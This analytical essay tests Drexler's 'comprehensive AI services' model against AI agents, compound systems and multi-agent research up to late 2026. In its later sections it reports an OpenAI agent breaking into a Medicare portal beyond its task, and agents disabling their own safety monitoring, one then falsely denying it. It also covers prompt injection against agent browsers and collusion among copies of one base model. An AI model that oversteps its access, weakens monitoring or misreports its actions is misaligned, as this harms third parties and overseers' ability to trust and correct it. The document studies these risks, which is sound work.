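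Many companies take a middle course and customize a general model. In November 2026, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. The models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. Barnett expected firms far behind the leader to have practically no customers, but a model only months behind can evidently attract plenty. The resulting services are specialized in Drexler's later sense, though each still begins as a general model.

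### Faults with a common ancestor

Services built on the same base model can inherit the same faults, as Barnett pointed out. Suppose 100 services each have a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, about one service fails in an average month. If every fault comes from the shared base model, the average is the same, but all 100 services fail together in about one month out of 100. A hospital with a main service and a backup would lose both in one month out of 10,000 if the faults were independent, and in one month out of 100 if they were shared. Real services fall somewhere in between, because fine-tuning adds some faults and removes others.

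Building services from the same model also weakens the checks that Drexler wanted them to perform on one another. In 2019 he listed similarity, such as a shared history or shared objectives, among the conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude in deceiving people. Two copies of one model have the same history until developers adapt them. Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can make models differ through training, fine-tuning and prompts, and can choose not to let them communicate or keep memories. Prompts are the weakest of these measures, because a model prompted to act as a critic has the same weights as one prompted to act as a planner.

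Using models from different companies should help more, but it doesn't guarantee a working backup. Every model in the humanoid test failed at the laundry, so switching suppliers would not have helped. The models probably failed because the task is hard rather than because they share a flaw.

Barnett thought there might be a compensating advantage, because a few central developers are easier to control than thousands. Repairs can spread as widely as faults, much as a correction to one self-driving car can reach the whole fleet. This works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, although every customer should then retest its service after each change. A company that has downloaded a model and fine-tuned its own copy does not receive the repair automatically, and may have to repeat the fine-tuning to use it. The House chairs, who regard the Chinese models as a security risk,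 warned that removing them from American companies later would take years.

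## Compound AI systems in engineering practice, from 2023

Companies seldom give customers a foundation model on its own. They usually put it inside a larger program with search engines, databases and other models. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether she can return one of the two pairs of boots she bought in November, and how much she would get back. Her request might go through six stages:

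1. A router, often a small model, classifies the question as routine and sends it to a cheap language model instead of an expensive one.
2. A retrieval program searches the shop's documents and finds the returns policy, which allows 30 days from delivery and deducts $5 for postage.
3. The language model reads the question and the policy. It cannot answer without the order, so it writes a request to the shop's database.
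4. The database, which serves as a tool here, returns the record: two pairs for $180, delivered on 6 November.
5. The model drafts an answer and a checker compares it with the policy and the order. The checker may be ordinary code that redoes the sum, or it may be another model. If it finds a mistake, it sends the draft back.
6. The customer reads that she can return one pair until 6 December for a refund of $85.

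Each component performs a service in Drexler's sense, mostly for other programs. The router does a crude version of the task matching he described, choosing among a handful of models. Retrieval lets the shop apply his limits on information by allowing the program to search only this customer's orders. A model trained on every customer's orders might reveal one customer's orders to another.

### The Berkeley article

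Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) named such products "compound AI systems" in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, which first appeared on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory in February 2024. The article defines such a system as one that uses several interacting components, which may include repeated calls to a model, search programs and outside tools.

Zaharia and colleagues argued that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. Google's AlphaCode 2, for instance, generated up to a million candidate programs for one coding problem and then filtered them. AlphaGeometry combined a language model that suggested constructions with a program that made exact geometric deductions.

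"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" gives a hypothetical example of why developers might prefer a compound system to a bigger model. If a model solves 30 percent of coding contest problems, tripling its training budget might raise that to 35 percent, while sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80 percent. Compound systems can also save money. The router FrugalGPT matched the quality of the best single service at up to 90 percent lower cost.

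The article left open whether ordinary code or a model should direct the work. A programmer could set the order of the six stages in the shop's assistant in code, and would then know every path a request can take. Alternatively, the model could decide which tool to call and when, as ChatGPT already did in 2024 and coding agents do now. Developers control a model in this role mainly through the tools and permissions they give it.

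Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to stay ahead of models used alone, even as models improved. So far they have, but the prediction was easy to meet because their definition includes a single model that can search the web and run code. CAIS is a stronger claim because it also concerns limits on what each service does.

### Shared interfaces

A product made of many services needs a way to connect them. Connecting ten AI applications to 50 tools takes 500 connectors if developers write a separate one for each pair. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 60.

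The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The owner of a calendar or a database sets up an MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can call it. A single request may need several calls. For example, to help a ChatGPT user prepare for a meeting, the system may need to check a calendar, find recent messages and emails, and read shared documents (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

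Agent2Agent (A2A) standardizes how one agent hands work to another, including one built by a different company. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging each handover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside apps.

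Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and A2A joined in August 2026. Anthropic said that MCP's existing maintainers would continue to run it.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated systems often fetch the same software repeatedly. Actual use has also grown quickly. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January. More than 150 organizations support A2A, which got its first stable version in March 2026.

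An agent card is much like the description a service would need in Drexler's space of tasks. But the agent's owner writes the card, whereas Drexler wanted to rely on records of past performance. The first stable version of A2A added signatures that help confirm who published a card, but they aren't evidence that the agent does good work.

The same interfaces also make a general agent more powerful, because it can use every tool that a narrow service can. A July 2026 revision of MCP made the protocol "stateless", meaning that each request contains everything the server needs to process it. This resembles Drexler's services that start afresh on every job, but it applies only to the connection with the tool, and the agent making the calls can still remember all of them. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) also describes an MCP extension for long jobs, in which the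 server returns an identifier that the client can use to collect the result later, even after a crash.

### Ten steps in a row

Connecting more services also creates more places for a job to go wrong. If a job has ten steps, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and any failure ruins the job, then the job succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

A checker can improve on this. Suppose it catches 80 percent of faulty steps, never rejects a sound one and allows one retry. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the share of faults the checker catches, then

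success per step = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

With these numbers, a step succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988. Ten such steps all succeed 0.988¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent of the time, so a fairly ordinary checker prevents almost three quarters of the failures.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a retry has the same 95 percent chance of success as a first attempt and the checker is equally likely to catch any fault. A shared base model can break both assumptions. If the model in the shop's assistant misreads "30 days from delivery" as 30 days from purchase, it may well do so again on the retry, and a checker that runs on the same model may accept the mistake.

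| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 60% |
| Checker catches 80% of faults, retry succeeds 95% of the time | 98.8% | 89% |
| Checker catches 80% of faults, retry succeeds 50% of the time | 97.0% | 74% |
| Checker catches 40% of faults, retry succeeds 50% of the time | 96.0% | 66% |

The figures in the last two rows are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the benefit can shrink. In the last row, the developer pays for a checker and gets only six or seven more successful jobs per hundred.

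Some kinds of dependence between faults are harmless. If the faults in all ten steps always occurred in the same 5 percent of jobs, the other 95 percent would succeed without any checker. Faults do damage when the checker misses them or the retry repeats them. Code that recalculates a refund doesn't fail in the same ways as the language model, but it can't check whether the model interpreted the policy correctly.

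### One agent or several

Developers can also divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions and record of the work, whereas a single agent with tools keeps everything in one continuous record.

Anthropic's research feature for Claude is a well-known example of the divided approach. A lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents that look for information in parallel, and another subagent handles citations. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal tests. Systems like this can use many times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) as a single agent, so a fair test of whether dividing the work helps has to allow the single agent a similar number.

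Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central orchestrator raised average success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. The worst, whose members did not communicate, lowered success from 56.8 to 17.0 percent.

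The difference came from the structure of the tasks. A financial analyst can examine company filings and news at the same time. To build a wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and then crafts the wall. A multi-agent team split these steps among three agents, although only the third had anything useful to do, and used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to help when a single agent succeeded less than about 45 percent of the time, and to hurt when it succeeded more often. If this holds generally, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the effect behind the threshold did not pass a stricter statistical check, and Kim and colleagues offer the threshold only as a practical rule.

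They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a central orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, but the teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45 percent rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and phone problems. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy, all running on the same model. In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 44 points). In the two cases where the rule predicted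 a benefit, the team's success rate was still 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The main reason for having separate agents was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but the team did not measurably reduce them.

However, this team had a serious design fault. The orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the tools, and the database agent did not exactly follow about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment, so a better team might have lost by less. The models were also fairly small. Yang and Shi cite other work from 2026 with similar findings, including a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues of teams that software had designed automatically. Most of these teams did worse than taking the most common of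 five answers from one model, at up to ten times the cost.

Faults like the one in Yang and Shi's team are common. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent work from seven software frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the failures fell into three groups: poor design of the system and its roles, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because even an organization of capable members can fail if it is badly structured. The catalogue helps explain where the drawbacks of coordination come from, though it doesn't show how often a single agent would have succeeded.

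A2A agents may have different owners, which creates further difficulties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that can arise only when agents serve different people or hold private information. Some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own history.

These results support Ngo's view that merging closely connected work is often more efficient, and they match Hanson's expectation that the efficiency of merging depends on the task. They are weaker evidence about Drexler's specialists, because most of the teams consisted of general models with different instructions. The small expert models that Belova and colleagues propose would add specialized knowledge to the division of labour.

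### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published case of such a team comes from mathematics. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, because a fluid starting at rest and given a smooth push can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

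OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organized groups of AI agents to work on the problem. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

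The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running on the same unreleased general model. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

Credit for the result is disputed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. The company said anonymized data from the two men's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this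 out.

A search for a proof can benefit from numbers in a way that a chain of ten steps cannot. In a chain every step has to succeed, but in a search one success is enough. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *q* of succeeding, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always will. The real agents shared ideas and a base model, so their attempts were not independent, and an idea that the model could never produce would be missing from all 10,000. Repeated attempts also help only if there is a reliable way to recognize a success. Lean can check proofs, but there is no comparable checker for a shop's returns policy.

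Using many agents also saves time, which comparisons at equal computing budgets leave out. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. This is an upper limit, because not all of the agents ran from the start. OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller team, and its model was also much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the size of the team contributed.

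### Copies as services

Under Drexler's broad definition, the agents were services, with OpenAI's staff and one another as clients. The project as a whole comes close to Shah's narrower definition because it had a definite product and was isolated and monitored, although OpenAI mentions no fixed deadline or budget.

The individual agents fit less well with Ngo's requirement that each service have a specific, known task. OpenAI describes giving versions of the problem to groups of agents, but not assigning a job to each agent. An agent that spent an hour checking a lemma was a lemma-checking service only for that hour. As with any general model in a narrow role, its surroundings had to limit what it could do. For example, it had a stored copy of the internet instead of a live connection.

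Drexler's open agency model fits the team of agents better than his 2019 report does, because it allows one AI model to fill every role. It also leaves people to choose the plan. OpenAI's staff made some of these choices when they moved agents to the most promising problem, but the agents worked out the mathematics among themselves.

Lean fits the original report best. It only checks proofs, no matter how capable the system that wrote them, and it shares no base model with the agents. It can confirm that a proof establishes the given statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant.

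## Autonomous agent products as a test of the model, 2024 to 2026

Drexler's comprehensive AI services include "stable, task-focused agents" such as self-driving cars. He doubted only that people would need broad agents with open-ended goals. Companies now sell agents that can attempt almost any kind of computer work, so his expectations can be compared with real products.

The 2019 report gives no dates, but five of its claims are definite enough to test:

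1. Services come before general agents. Drexler wrote that superintelligent-level services "will (or readily could)" precede agents of the same level. A broad agent that arrived while services still had large gaps would count against this.
2. Deployed systems stay the same between releases, so developers can test each version before anyone relies on it.
3. Agents are "products, not development tools". They come out of AI research but do not drive it.
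4. Buyers have little reason to want broad, open-ended agents, because services can do the same work.
5. Tasks stay bounded.

Drexler made some of these claims about a future with comprehensive AI services, and the services available in December 2026 were still far from comprehensive. The products can show current trends in what developers build and buyers choose, but they can't establish the eventual outcome.

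### Agents in a sandbox, 2024

Cognition announced Devin, one of the first widely noticed coding agents, in March 2024. A programmer described a task in everyday language, and Devin worked on it in a sandbox, an isolated computer with its own command line, code editor and browser. That October, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let Claude operate ordinary software. A developer's program sent Claude a screenshot, Claude returned an action such as a click, and the program carried it out and sent the next screenshot.

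Computer use let a model act on systems that engineers had not connected it to. A model that can use a mouse can open whatever is on the screen, such as a payroll system, so developers had to restrict the machine it ran on. Anthropic advised them to run Claude in an isolated environment with few privileges, keep login details away from it and have a person confirm important steps. Claude also remembered nothing between sessions unless the developer's program supplied a record. Apart from the general model inside them, these agents were close to Drexler's bounded services. They also made too many mistakes to run unsupervised for long.

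### Browsers and command lines, 2025

A year later there were many more agents to choose from. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The limits on four well-known products varied widely:

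| Agent | Where it acted | When a person had to approve | How a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | A virtual computer run by OpenAI | Before sensitive steps, such as paying | By watching and interrupting |
| Claude Code | The user's own files and command line | Before edits and commands, by default | By interrupting |
| Perplexity Comet | The user's web browser | Not after the task had started | No easy way until it finished |
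| HubSpot Breeze | A company's records and internal tools | By default, but not if an event triggered the agent | No documented way |

The agents also differed in what they remembered between sessions. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory feature for the agent at launch because a malicious web page could trick the agent into revealing earlier conversations. Claude Code started each session afresh but could read a file of project notes.

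In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads text that an attacker has planted in a web page and treats it as an instruction. Security researchers found several such weaknesses in the Comet browser in 2025, including one that let attackers extract data from services connected to it. The same weakness would do less damage in a sandbox without the user's accounts, so where an agent acts can matter as much as how well its developer trained it.

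Breeze shows how a bounded task can become part of an arrangement with no set end. If a company sets up an agent to answer each new customer email, each answer is a short task with a clear end, but the agent keeps answering new emails until someone switches it off. Six of the 30 agents could run this way, triggered by events and with no person involved while they worked.

Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business agents were often at level 1 or 2 during design and at 3 to 5 once in use. According to the AI Agent Index website, autonomy rose as releases became more frequent.

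Drexler expected stable products to go through long testing before release. Developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had a report on the safety of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so some of the tests and stop controls they did not find may exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

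### Agents hired by the job, 2026

By 2026, people could give an AI agent work that took days. The newsletter Latent Space compared paying a person $200 to $1,000 a day to build a benchmark for AI models with paying $100 for GPT-6 to build it over two days. The job included estimating costs, managing a budget, scaling up test runs and collecting ratings from people. The task had a definite product, but the agent needed a range of skills that Drexler would have expected several services to supply.

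OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in the year, has looser limits. It runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, keeps notes between conversations and can start work on a schedule. The owner decides what it can access, which may include email and private files. An owner can use it for a single task or leave it running for months.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who used several AI agents instead of hiring staff. One gathered market research from websites, another searched patent databases for prototype ideas, and a third forecast revenue. After the founder's initial instructions, the agents worked without human oversight. Each agent had a separate job, as in Drexler's division of labour, but the arrangement lacked the reviewers he wanted between the parts. Kolt points out that the research agent might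 have broken the websites' terms and that a flattering forecast might amount to misrepresentation.

The team OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem was much larger but more restricted, since it worked for days without live internet access.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual measure of these agents' progress is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

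chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 20 percent of attempts at 16-hour tasks.

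The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The horizon is also an average over tasks that vary a good deal. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

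The estimates are very uncertain for the best models. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), METR's December 2025 evaluation put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The next month, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of them. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

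*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

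A 40-hour week is about eight times the estimate for Opus 4.5, but the uncertainty in that estimate alone means the true increase could be anything from twofold to 22-fold. METR also changed the tasks in between. Furthermore, equal multiples of the time horizon do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looks, but this is no reason to discount the recent doublings, because difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

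The new tests also included work that no program can score. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Agents are therefore most reliable on tasks with clear, checkable results, so buyers have a practical reason to keep jobs well defined.

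Longer jobs weaken Drexler's argument about power, though, because an agent doing a job that would take a person a week has more opportunity to take indirect steps, such as acquiring a second computer.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both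 public and non-public files.

The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, deleted data or kept its access. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

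The clearest failure was that the task limited the agent's subject but did not effectively limit its methods, while a live internet connection let it reach other people's computers. The instruction was not at fault, since research on medical spending is an ordinary request that a human researcher would not have taken as permission to break into a server. There is also no sign that the agent had a secret goal, since the data it took was relevant to the job.

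Training probably also played a part, because an agent that gave enough weight to other people's permission would have stopped when the first institute's data turned out to be closed. In this sense, the goal the users had given the agent was incomplete. Bostrom's pi calculator has the same problem on a vast scale. In this case, a modest goal gave the agent a reason to take something that was not its own, and breaking in was easy enough to be worth the effort.

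### Instructions taken as permission

The Medicare breach was one of 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most of these cases dated from May or June. Dividing 19 by the billions of runs would not give a reliable rate of misbehavior, because nobody outside the company knows how many cases the reviewers missed.

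Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to finish their work, but that the company also said it had no satisfying explanation.

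The users' instructions mattered more here than in the Medicare breach, because the agents read them too broadly. Clearer wording might have helped, but people can't list everything that a routine request does not permit. The bounds on the agents also failed, because the agents could weaken the system meant to monitor them. Drexler's approach would put monitoring where the monitored system cannot change it, so a misread instruction would do much less harm.

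The false denial is harder to explain by bounds or wording. It could have been a simple error, because language models often describe their own actions incorrectly, or it could have come from a learned tendency to hide rule-breaking, which would be a failure of goals. A single denial is not enough to tell which.

### The predictions scored

| Prediction | Record to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
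| Services come before general agents | Broad agents arrived while services still had large gaps, but no AGI agent in Drexler's sense has appeared | Wrong about broad agents, right so far about AGI agents |
| Deployed systems are stable between releases | Each model version stays fixed, but its notes, tools and permissions can change | Right about models, only partly right about products |
| Agents are products and not the means of progress | Agents do much of the leading companies' research work, under human direction | Wrong as worded |
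| Buyers have little reason to want broad, open-ended agents | Buyers want broad abilities, but mostly for definite jobs | Wrong about breadth, undecided about open-ended goals |
| Tasks stay bounded | Most jobs still have an end, but they are getting longer, and limits on their effects have failed | Partly right, and weakening |

The score for stability would be higher if versions lasted longer, because a fixed version helps only if testers have time to examine it. METR added five successive OpenAI models to its measurements between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. One measurement takes at least a week or two, and in May METR still had no figure for GPT-5.5. Customers may also not know which version they are using. Breeze selects among OpenAI's models automatically, so the model behind a company's agent could change without the company doing anything.

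The third prediction is the most clearly wrong, though events have not refuted Drexler's case against self-modifying agents. It is also uncertain how much agents contribute to AI progress. METR thought it likely that AI had caused the recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

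Evidence about buyers is limited, even though there are many products. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62 percent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents, but this doesn't show how many relied on them. The index excludes agents that do only one kind of work, such as legal analysis, so it can't show whether customers prefer general agents to specialized ones.

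### A service or a general agent

Drexler could answer that most of these products fit his model. In 2019 he wrote that agents that are "artificial, intelligent, and general are surely useful", and he counted the services they provide as part of CAIS. On this reading, someone who uses GPT-6 to build a benchmark is buying a service, as they would from a versatile contractor. The client supplies the goal, the work ends when the benchmark is ready, and the agent's other abilities are irrelevant.

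This defence relies on Drexler's broad definition of a service, which almost any agent with a client would meet. Shah's narrower definition, which requires bounds, is a better test. The two-day benchmark job meets it if the budget is fixed, but an OpenClaw agent that watches its owner's affairs indefinitely does not, even though it has a client.

On the other reading, the market has chosen the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. Companies could have sold thousands of agents that could each do only one task, but the leading ones put most of their effort into a few general models. Kolt quotes OpenAI's stated aim of building "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Customers benefit because they don't have to find and connect a new service for each task. The Medicare breach shows the risk, since a system built only to summarize spending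 statistics would have been unable to break into a server.

The second reading is right about ability. The market has not so far chosen agents that set their own final goals, the part of the older picture that worried people most. But the owner of a product with broad abilities largely decides what goals it pursues. The owner can give an agent a bounded task, such as reconciling last month's accounts, or an open-ended one, such as making as much money as it can. Staufer and colleagues use "make money" as their example of a high-level objective, although an agent could qualify for the index with as few as three autonomous tool calls. Drexler had warned that people might build "money-maximizers" and that these would present "particularly difficult problems". He was thinking of agents built for that purpose, but the owner of a general agent may only have to type a different request.

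## Agency arising from connected services

A group of services, each harmless by itself, might come to pursue a goal that nobody chose. That would be a harder case for the services model than an owner telling a general agent to make money, because the owner at least chose that goal. Drexler writes that people in AI safety had widely assumed that any system of highly capable, rational agents would act as a single agent. If they were right, dividing AI into services would do little for safety.

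### Why services need not act as one agent

Bostrom's ideal agent has one utility function, but Drexler points out that there is no standard way to combine the utility functions of several agents. Suppose three services rank three designs for a bridge. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under majority vote, the group's preferences form a cycle that no utility function can describe. Rational agents can also reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available outcome.

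Drexler also argues that clients of separate services can consult a service's competitor, which they can't do within a single agent. This applies only if clients can reach the services separately. Customers of a compound product usually deal only with the orchestrator and see only what it passes on.

Drexler also argues that fixed functions can't bargain or adapt to another agent's purposes. That was true of the 2016 translation program, but a language model with fixed weights can read a message, answer it and take the reply into account, so two of them can negotiate within a single job. To rule out bargaining, developers have to control messages and memory as well as weights.

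These arguments show that a group of services doesn't have to act as one agent, but they don't rule it out. A company, for example, may steadily pursue profit even when its directors disagree about almost everything.

### Conditions for collusion

Drexler wants to get reliable answers from AI systems that nobody fully trusts by having some propose answers and others criticize them. This fails if the systems collude. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder, and argues that good engineering tends to produce the opposites anyway. The last column of the table below applies his list to services that all run on one base model.

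| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Services on one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems have to cooperate | Many have to cooperate | Extra copies add little, since they tend to decide alike |
| Defectors | Partial cooperation is enough | One honest critic can spoil it | If one critic goes along, the others probably will too |
| Diversity | Systems share a history and objectives | Their histories and objectives differ | They share a history, though fine-tuning and prompts add differences |
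| Memory | Decisions repeat and all can see them | Each system decides once and sees little | Developers can still start every job afresh |
| Shared knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | They lack much of this knowledge | Developers can withhold facts, but a copy may guess what the others will do |

A shared base model therefore leaves the condition on memory intact and weakens the other four. Copies may not even need to communicate to act alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause. If two copies have learned the same bad habit, cutting the connection between them will not stop either from following it. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that a shared failure can look exactly like real agreement to an observer, because every system reaches the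 same conclusion with high confidence.

The same similarity makes it easier for AI systems to work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists this similarity among the advantages AI groups have over human groups, since copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims.

Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, almost isolated from each other, each infer that the others exist and decide to collude in deceiving people. He replies that systems this capable would also infer that some of the judges and competitors were unlike them, and that deception was risky. This reply works only if developers include some systems that actually differ.

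German petrol stations provide some evidence about Drexler's list of conditions that help collusion, which includes few sellers, repeated decisions and visible prices. From 2017, many stations adopted software that set prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adoption raised profit margins by 9 percent across all markets with competition, and by 28 percent in markets with two sellers. The programs were much simpler than language models and may have learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it. Higher margins are only indirect evidence of collusion, because better software might also raise profits honestly, but that would not obviously explain why the effect was so much larger with two sellers.

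### The services model as a causal diagram

Drexler warned in his chapter on risks that connected services might develop unintended and dangerous agent-like behaviour, and he asked for research on how to prevent it. He thought the concern was real because evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expected harmful interactions among services to be routine, which would at least give researchers practice in dealing with them. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) had already remarked in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a system of specialized AI tools might, as a whole, gain the properties of an agent.

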